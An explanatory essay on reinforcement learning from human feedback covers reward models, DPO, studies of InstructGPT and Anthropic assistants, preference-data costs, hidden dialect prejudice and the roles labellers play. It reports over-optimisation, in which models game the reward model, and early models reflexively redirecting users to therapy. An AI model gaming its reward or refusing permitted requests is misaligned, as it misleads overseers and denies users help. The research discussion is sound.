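# Human feedback as a training signal for language models: ethical risks and benefits

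## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, and the developers of Claude, Llama and many other models have used it since. Human feedback in the broad sense is any human judgement of a model's output that a developer uses for training, from a paid comparison to a user's thumbs-up.

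Most of the people who make the comparisons are paid. Developers call them labellers, annotators or raters. Ethical questions about the method concern how companies treat these people, whose opinions they represent, and what kind of model results from rewarding answers people like. All of these depend on what happens to a judgement after someone makes it.

### What pre-training leaves undone

A developer first pre-trains a language model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but is not yet trained to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B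 gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Base models also reproduce the patterns of their training text indiscriminately, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that this often results in misinformation and toxicity.

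The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format, but the examples don't show it what to avoid. The method also requires people who can write good answers, which is far harder than telling a good answer from a bad one.

Many requests have no correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. Nobody has a formula for scoring the poems, as they would for checking an answer about who is president, so a person's choice has to be used instead.

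### From several answers to a stored comparison

Later developers followed a procedure that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. They wrote example answers for the fine-tuning stage, which used about 13,000 prompts, and then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts.

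Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Each comparison is a record that a person judged one of two answers to the same prompt to be better. A collection of these records is called preference data, and a developer can reuse it in later training.

The record only compares the two answers, so one is marked as better even if both are wrong. It also contains less information than the labeller's judgement. Some early projects had labellers mark their choice on an eight-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", but kept only which answer they preferred. The scale had no midpoint, so those labellers could not declare a tie.

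Developers make many decisions before labelling begins. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out its models in a test interface, with a limit of 200 per customer, and the resulting dataset was more than 96 per cent English. It also had to decide what labellers should do when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user in the training data, but told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

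Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, because they work best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one. Developers therefore collect them in rounds. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches, while the two sides are still adjusting the instructions.

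### Fitting the reward model

Labellers cannot judge every answer that a model generates during training. The developer therefore uses the preference data to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward r.

To get from numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If the strength of an answer is e^r, the chance that a labeller picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths added together, which simplifies to:

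P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers either one is 50 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting all rewards so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero.

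Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises the average, over all comparisons, of:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer has a much higher reward than the rejected one. When the rejected answer has a much higher reward, the loss is roughly equal to the difference between the two rewards.

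If 70 of 100 labellers pick answer A over answer B, and the reward model predicts that a labeller will pick A with probability P, the average loss is −0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P). This is smallest at P = 0.7, which in the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a reward gap of r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The average loss is 0.61 at that gap, compared with 0.69 at a gap of zero. A gap of 2 predicts that 88 per cent will pick A and raises the loss to 0.73, so in this case an overconfident reward model does worse than one that scores both answers equally.

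This step also aggregates many people's differing judgements into one training signal. The only effect of the 30 labellers who picked B is to make the gap somewhat smaller, and the gap would be the same 0.85 if all 100 labellers had been unsure and their choices had split the same way. Losing this distinction matters a good deal when labellers disagree for a reason.

A real reward model has to fit one set of parameters to tens of thousands of prompts, so it only approximates such values. Ouyang and colleagues measured how closely by splitting their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices of labellers they had not trained on, against 72.4 per cent for those they had. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's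 choice about as well as another labeller would have.

### Training the language model against the score

In the last stage, the developer draws a prompt, the language model generates an answer, and the reward model, rather than a labeller, scores the whole answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage.

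That is a weakness, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labellers. If training pushes hard enough, the language model drifts into answers that score well and that no labeller would have liked, a failure known as over-optimisation. Developers guard against it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π gives the probabilities that the model in training assigns to possible answers, and π_start gives the probabilities that the model assigned before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_start(y | x)) over the answers that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting version.

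The problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into −β times the average of log[π / (π_start × exp(r/β))]. Apart from a constant, that is −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_start × exp(r/β). A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is:

π_best(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

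Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

The choice of β greatly affects how often the trained model gives each answer. Suppose the starting model produces answers A and B from the earlier example, with their gap of 0.85, equally often. At β = 1, the exact solution produces A and B in a ratio of 7 to 3, matching the labellers' split. At β = 0.5, A's share of the two rises to about 84 per cent. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are nearly 4,800 to one, although the labellers and the reward model have not changed. Actual training stops short of the exact solution but moves towards it.

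The developer makes other decisions at this stage too, such as which prompts to practise on and when to stop. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary next-token training on the original training text, because the new models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, even though labellers strongly preferred their answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward as β log(π/π_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the probabilities that the language model and its starting version assign to the answers. The developer can then train directly on the stored comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to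 the rejected one. According to Lambert, several studies found slightly better quality with reinforcement learning, but developers still use DPO widely because it is simpler. Nothing changes for the labeller, since DPO uses the same comparisons and the same assumption about what a choice reveals.

### Other kinds of human feedback

Comparisons are the standard form, but people's judgements also reach training in other ways.

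| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers, or ranks several | Which answer won each pair |
| Rating | Scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 5 | Pairs made from a higher-scored and a lower-scored answer |
| Written answer or correction | Writes a better answer, or says what is wrong | Text to imitate, or comments to learn from |
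| Expert scoring guide | Lists what a good answer to a given prompt must contain | Marks that another model awards against the list |
| Thumbs up or down | Marks one answer while using the product | A label of good or bad, with nothing to compare it to |
| Clicks and other behaviour | Keeps reading, closes the tab, asks again | A guess at whether the person was satisfied |

A project can collect several kinds of feedback at once. OpenAI's labellers also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The company used these labels to evaluate its models. Scoring guides, usually called rubrics, combine human and AI judgement. Lambert classes them as AI feedback, meaning judgements that another model makes in place of a person, but the expert who writes the guide decides what counts.

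User behaviour is the easiest kind of feedback to collect but the hardest to interpret. Someone who asks the same question twice may have received a bad answer or may just want a second version. Lambert warns that developers can adopt such measures without examining how they interact with the product that generates them. Even an explicit thumbs-down may not be used for training, because some companies use these signals only to compare models.

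### The place of human feedback in 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, people supplied both the example answers and the comparisons. Developers now have two substitutes, AI feedback and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly with verifiable rewards and used reward models based on general preferences only in the last stage, to refine it. In several recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialist models, largely with reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model.

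AI-generated data has replaced some kinds of human data more than others. Lambert, in the edition of November 2026, reports that model-written example answers have largely replaced human-written ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear how far this has happened with preference data. Academic experiments find that AI comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading developers still treat their human comparisons as an advantage over competitors. They also keep paying for human comparisons even though these are more expensive, which suggests that the two are not interchangeable for their purposes. Only the companies know the exact mix of human and AI data in their latest models.

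In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute the growing reliance on RLHF to the lack of reliable automatic verifiers for many realistic language tasks. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they apply it.

The companies' disclosures fit that description. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training after pre-training as aimed at the values in the company's constitution, a written account of how its models should behave. It also states that Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family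 lists human-preference data alongside instruction and reinforcement learning data, and adds that the company trains its models on users' chats with the Gemini apps.

Some of the human work has moved to other stages of the process. Developers now also buy prompts, which determine the topics a model practises on, and problems at the limit of what current models can solve. People still write the benchmarks and reference answers that developers use to judge the finished model, including those that an AI judge applies.

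## What scalable preference data makes possible

The case for human feedback starts from people's ability to recognise good answers they could not write or define. In the Anthropic study *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected the method to help most where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize".

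The other benefits come from storing the judgements. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can score millions of answers without more labelling. Other developers can train on the same comparisons, and outsiders can inspect them and remove or relabel the bad ones. Labelling doesn't require programming, so people outside the developer can also influence how a model behaves. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

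### The summarisation study

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested the method at OpenAI on Reddit posts that included short summaries by the posters. They trained some models only to imitate those summaries, and trained others further against a reward model built from labellers' comparisons. They then measured how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the poster's own.

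A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61 per cent of the time, while a model ten times larger trained only by imitation won 43 per cent. One reason is that training by imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a harmless synonym. It also teaches the model to reproduce careless summaries along with good ones.

Labellers might have preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries just because they tended to be longer. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which labellers preferred them by about five percentage points, but labellers still chose the summaries of the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65 per cent of the time.

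The study also compared labellers with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that scores a summary by its overlap in wording with a reference summary. ROUGE matched labellers' judgements about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50 per cent of the time on summaries from the feedback-trained models, which is no better than guessing.

The reward model did better, including on changes it had not seen in training. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. It was weaker on edits that made a summary shorter, preferring 63 per cent of them, while people preferred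 76 per cent. So it had extended the labellers' judgement to new text, but with an added bias towards longer summaries.

The language model's training also carried over to news articles. Without any training on news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter model summarised the articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned to do so.

Collecting the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the researchers could not afford an equivalent amount of carefully written summaries. The study therefore shows that human feedback beats imitating what Reddit users happened to write, but leaves open whether paying for comparisons works better than spending the same money on good examples.

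### From summaries to general assistants

InstructGPT extended the method to any task OpenAI's customers requested. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, which is a fairer test of a base model. The final reinforcement learning run took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

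The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent. Tasks in such collections tend to be easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

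Results on truthfulness and harm were mixed:

| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Inventing information when the answer should come only from a supplied text | 21 per cent of answers, against 41 per cent |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misleading questions | Better in general, but slightly worse for the 1.3-billion-parameter model |
| Toxic output when the prompt asks for respect | About 25 per cent less |
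| Toxic output with no such request | About the same |
| Toxic output when the prompt asks for it | Much more |
| Two benchmarks of social bias | No improvement |

The toxicity results make sense if the model mainly learned to follow instructions. Because OpenAI had prioritised helpfulness in training, the model also became more useful to people with harmful requests.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two kinds of comparison. In about 118,000 comparisons, workers chose the more helpful answer. In about 44,000 others, workers tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons were easy to provoke. Models trained on both kinds were much less harmful and still helpful.

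Early versions, however, told users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. The harmfulness data showed which answers were worst but contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, so the easiest way to score well was to avoid the subject.

The crowdworkers preferred the final model's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because many of the prompts were easy. Their results on standard benchmarks are more informative, since most of these have known answers. Training on human feedback lowered small models' scores. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and did about as well as before when given some. For large models, at least, developers could make the assistant more helpful without losing much ability.

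The study also found a limit to the method. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the model gave a fluent answer with small errors that most readers would miss without a reference book, and labellers can't penalise mistakes they don't notice. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback is a poor way to train for honesty, or for any goal where human judgement is not the best source of information.

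### Whether other people would agree

An objection to much of this evidence is that developers trained the models to produce answers that labellers like, then asked labellers whether they liked the answers.

Ouyang and colleagues tested part of the objection by hiring a second group of labellers who had supplied no training data. The test prompts also came from customers whose requests were not in the training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the 40 people who labelled its training data.

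But the second group came from the same vendors as the first, although its members were a little less alike because they had skipped the screening test. The comparison can't show how doctors, teenagers or people who never use such platforms would judge the answers. Ouyang and colleagues called it preliminary and said that broader groups needed study.

Scores on benchmarks with known answers, and counts of invented information that labellers could check against a supplied text, depend least on taste. These results support the view that human feedback made models more capable and more reliable at some tasks. There is weaker evidence that people in general find the answers better.

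### What a comparison costs and what it still adds

The price of a human comparison depends on the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project to build reward models, put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking ten seconds to five minutes. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated $1.30 per pair from the labour costs of an earlier collection. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course based on the textbook, puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

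AI-generated comparisons cost Banerjee and colleagues between one and two cents each. For $1,000, a developer could get 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-generated ones on helpfulness. The researchers spent the same amount on each kind, used the data to train three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and had another AI model judge the results.

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Human data on helpfulness made little difference until the budget reached $13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons, when it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human data on summarisation never caught up with synthetic data.

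This is a strong result for anyone with a small budget, but it doesn't isolate the value of human judgement. The synthetic datasets differed in their answers as well as their judges, so better answers could explain some of the advantage. Larger models might also respond differently.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) suggests that when synthetic data is plentiful, people add more by helping to sort good data from bad than by supplying it in bulk. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement. Performance rose steadily once the team curated the data, with people verifying fewer than 500,000 pairs and software handling tens of millions more. The paper attributes most of the gains to human effort but also says the largest gains came in the automated stage. Both can be true if the automated stage relied on what people had already checked.

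### Open collections

Anyone can reuse a published comparison without paying for the labelling again. OpenAI released its summary comparisons, and Anthropic released its helpfulness data. Anthropic also reused its helpfulness comparisons to train the initial models in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Banerjee and colleagues were still using both collections in 2026.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built by more than 13,500 volunteers, with 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of their quality. The project released everything because such data is expensive and often belongs to companies. Models trained on it did better on standard benchmarks than their base versions. The release let universities and small developers study and train assistants without a vendor contract.

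It also gave the volunteers a direct way to influence a model, which users of commercial systems rarely have. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that most users have little control over how developers design these systems.

Publishing preference data also lets outsiders find faults in it. Stanford Human Preferences, a widely used collection, infers preferences from Reddit votes. It treats one comment as better than another if it was posted later but scored higher. When Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on it, all three got worse. Restricting the topics and filtering by score didn't fix the problem. The researchers suggest that votes also reward humour, visibility and fitting in with a community.

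Outsiders cannot run such a test on the leading companies' private data. Lambert says that very few open models come with fully open human preference data, and that vendors' contracts often restrict its release. Preference data could let outsiders audit how a company's instructions shape its data and, through that data, its model's behaviour, but for most commercial models this isn't currently possible.

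Bai and colleagues proposed that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise build a high-quality preference dataset, and argued for keeping such data separate from commercial data. They wrote that the risk of misuse, a reason for withholding models, did not apply to this data. Yet they also pointed out that a developer could reverse the sign of the objective and train a model to be harmful. Other researchers had done something similar by accident, producing a version of GPT-2 that favoured negative sentiment. The risk is real, but keeping the data secret would do little to stop a determined group, which could collect its own for around a dollar per comparison.

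### Why refusing human feedback is not neutral

No small group of paid workers has an obvious right to decide how a model used by millions should behave. Leaving labellers out would not avoid this problem, because the behaviour of a model trained without their feedback also comes from people's choices.

Ouyang and colleagues call the pre-training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The people who wrote the pages were not trying to show an assistant how to behave.

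The web does not represent everyone equally either, and developers' filters can make this worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major datasets. A developer who rejects human feedback because labellers are unrepresentative still relies on the people who wrote the web pages and those who designed the filters.

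This argument shows that a developer who releases a model is responsible for how it behaves, whichever training method the developer uses, but not that paid comparisons are the best method. The developer could also use written examples or principles, or not release the model. Tuning may also give the model's behavior greater consequences, because people are more likely to take advice from a polished assistant than from a system that rambles.

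Human feedback doesn't remove the influence of the web text either. Under the exact solution given earlier for the best possible model, the odds between two answers A and B after training are:

π_best(A) / π_best(B) = π_start(A) / π_start(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the two answers have the same reward, the last factor is one and the odds don't change. Suppose the starting model gives A four times as often as B because of a prejudice in its training text. If labellers have no preference between the answers, and the reward model scores them equally, the trained model will still give A four times as often. Real training is less exact, and training on one kind of answer can affect another. Still, human feedback will probably reduce the prejudice that labellers notice and leave much of the rest.

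### Open and hidden prejudice

Bai and colleagues saw signs of this in 2022. Their trained models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group, but it was unclear whether the differences between groups had shrunk. The models' gender biases closely followed those of the underlying language model. The researchers worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface".

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models for open and hidden prejudice. To test for open prejudice, they asked models directly about African Americans. To test for hidden prejudice, they showed models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with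 translations into standard American English that kept the meaning.

They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, by rating the adjectives most strongly associated with each group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

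Only the first change was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" when asked directly, but with words such as "lazy" when given only text in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because developers know about open racism and try to remove it, while few look for hidden racism.

Such associations can affect decisions. In hypothetical murder trials, the models Hofmann and colleagues tested chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English. Most of these models were not trained on human feedback, so that training did not create the problem. The danger is that a model that passes a test for open prejudice looks safe to use for such decisions.

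GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested this effect more directly in *Aligning to What?* by training two open base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, on Anthropic's published comparisons. Hidden associations barely changed under any of the training methods they tried, while open ones changed more easily. Translating the comparisons into African American English shifted the associations somewhat but left the overall pattern in place. Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, a less one-sided pattern than Hofmann's results would suggest.

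Other work suggests that training can make hidden prejudice worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that the trained versions of Llama 3 agreed with almost no openly racist statements but showed more bias than the base models on word-association tests. In ambiguous contexts they were 52 per cent less likely to treat "black" and "white" as referring to race, so they may have failed to apply what they had learned about avoiding racism. These results reflect all of Meta's training after pre-training, of which human comparisons were only one part.

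The reward model can add its own bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about four percentage points less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower. Labellers may not be able to correct this because people have implicit biases too, as *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) points out.

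The problem persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate versions of tweets in two dialects for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects grew when a model was shown both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect widened the gap further. This complicates the idea that models' prejudice stays hidden whenever the subject is explicit, although Hofmann and colleagues had named a racial group rather than a dialect.

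Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when the model compared them side by side.

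## What a labeller's judgement is taken to stand for

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a model to score a tweet equally in both dialects. They had already decided that equal scores were right, and would have called it bias if people had rated one dialect lower. In most training on human feedback, the model instead learns whatever the labellers choose. A developer who thinks that 60 out of 100 labellers chose badly has to decide whether to correct or follow them.

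Whose judgements should count depends on what the labellers are hired to do. A developer would hire one group to apply its policy, another to judge drug doses and another to speak for the public. Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that developers rarely make clear which of these jobs they want labellers to do, and that the design of the labelling depends on the job.

### Extension, evidence and authority

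In the role that Coyne calls extension, labellers apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. A good labeller predicts what the developer would say. The developer can change any label it later disagrees with, because the label stood only for the developer's opinion.

Labellers who provide evidence tell the developer something it doesn't know, either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Judging facts usually takes expertise or first-hand experience. To learn a community's opinion, the developer can sample the community or ask people who are good at judging what others think. In both cases, the developer would be irrational to ignore the answers without some reason to doubt them.

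If labellers have authority, the developer has a reason to act on their judgements because of who they are, even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares such labellers to a "mini-legislature". A single labeller doesn't have this authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to follow its decisions. Developers rarely agree to this explicitly.

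Published projects differ in the role they give labellers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT with their own preferences as researchers, and they screened labellers partly for agreement with the researchers, so Coyne classes the project as extension. Bai and colleagues let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", which is closer to treating their judgement as evidence. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues. A jury of people determines whether a classifier calls a comment toxic, but the developer still chooses which groups are on the jury and in what proportions.

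### An example with song lyrics

Suppose a user asks a model to explain a song lyric that contains a slur. Answer A prints the word, and answer B masks it with asterisks. The developer shows both to 100 labellers, and 60 choose A. The table shows how Coyne's account applies to this case.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the work | What to do with the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
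| Extension | People who predict the developer's choices well | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with gold-standard labels, which the developer fixed in advance | Use the majority answer, unless the developer disagrees |
| Evidence about facts | People who know how the word affects those it targets | Given what you know, would printing the word cause harm? | See whether labellers agree with one another | Usually use the majority answer |
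| Evidence about community views | A sample of the community, or good judges of its opinion | Would most people find answer A offensive? | Don't treat disagreement as error | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the model be able to print this word? | Don't treat disagreement as error | Apply whatever decision rule is fair |

If 100 labellers are a random sample of the public and 60 of them prefer response A, then an estimated 60% of the public prefers it, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Recording only that A won would lose the proportion the developer wanted to measure.

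The usual argument for following a majority on questions of fact is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 labellers independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, perhaps because they are judging a slur and none of them belongs to the group it targets, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Hiring more people like them would make the majority even more likely to be wrong. Coyne therefore recommends a diverse group for judging harm, since some harms may be visible only to people who could suffer them.

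If the labellers have authority, a majority vote is a natural starting point. People accept losing one vote more readily when they can expect to win others. But people targeted by slurs might lose every time, which is a reason to consider giving their votes more weight.

Coyne recommends judging offensiveness by evidence of community views. That evidence would show whether a slur offends people, but not whether the model should print it, because someone can find a slur offensive and still want an accurate quotation. In an ordinary comparison, the labeller is asked only which answer is better, and so answers both questions with one click.

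### Combinations that fail

A developer can't treat the same labellers' judgement both as authoritative and as an extension of its staff's judgement. The labellers' authority would depend on their independence, which the developer removes if it selects them for agreeing with its staff or overrules them when they disagree.

Treating labellers' judgements as an extension of the developer's also usually conflicts with treating them as evidence of what is true, because labellers can't follow both the developer's opinion and the truth when the two differ. The two approaches are compatible if the developer's own aim is to get the facts right or to follow community opinion. Such a developer should choose labellers who are good at that, even if they are nothing like its staff.

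A judgement can be both evidence and authoritative. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

Coyne names three ways a muddled project can go wrong. One is self-defeat, where parts of the project undermine one another. For example, a company that wants to learn community standards but drops labellers who disagree with its staff will mostly learn its staff's standards. Anthropic's early project is a milder case. It relied on workers' own judgement but also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which Coyne accepts may have been necessary in practice.

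Labels become inconsistent when labellers don't know whose standards they are meant to apply. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". If one labeller takes "harmless" to mean whatever company policy allows, another applies a personal standard and a third guesses what most people think, the reward model learns a mixture of all three.

Coyne suggests that fragmentation partly explains why labellers so often disagree. This is plausible but untested, and clear instructions would not remove every disagreement. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a statement blaming immigrants for all of a country's problems, which some people consider hate speech and others a political opinion. An experiment that changed only the instructions could show how much of the disagreement comes from labellers'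 confusion about their role.

The last failure is misattribution, in which a developer's public account of the labelling doesn't match what the developer did. A company that picks the labellers, tells them what to prefer and discards answers it dislikes keeps most of the control, and therefore most of the responsibility, even if it says that it trusted experts or deferred to representatives of the public. Coyne calls this misattribution "responsibility laundering", adapting the term "agency laundering" from Rubel, Castro and Pham.

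Coyne presents this as a risk and doesn't show that any particular company has done it. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific criticism. The researchers who proposed the three criteria in its title wrote in 2021 that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. A year later, Bai and colleagues left the definitions to crowdworkers, explaining that they wanted to test training techniques, not prescribe what the words meant. That is a reasonable defence of an experiment, but it wouldn't excuse a company that did the same with a product. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) likewise holds that the organisation building an application must answer for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

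Labellers may also act as extensions of their employer without being told to. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that paid labellers have an incentive to give the answers they expect their employers to want, and that most of these employers are American or at least Western. A company could therefore sincerely report that its labellers judged freely, even if their answers reflected its own views.

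### Separate pipelines and how to weigh them

Coyne recommends splitting the labelling into separate pipelines, each with its own labellers, instructions and checks. On tone, labellers' judgements could be treated as an extension of the developer's own, since no tone is objectively correct and the developer has a legitimate interest in its product's style. On medication doses, their judgements should serve as evidence about facts.

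Coyne would use authority to decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in the decision to refuse because it has political consequences. A vote to refuse would still withhold a true answer from people who asked for it, so a public decision can conflict with factual accuracy even with separate pipelines.

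Separate pipelines require more labelling and computing, and Coyne accepts that at some point adding another would not be worthwhile. There could also be many of them, because "helpfulness" alone covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Anthropic's separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness show that a limited version is practical.

The developer must still combine the results. Suppose that one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores inoffensiveness. Printing the slur leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 1.5 on inoffensiveness. If the developer gives inoffensiveness a weight of w and helpfulness a weight of 1 − w, the combined lead for printing the word is:

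(1 − w) × 1 − w × 1.5 = 1 − 2.5w

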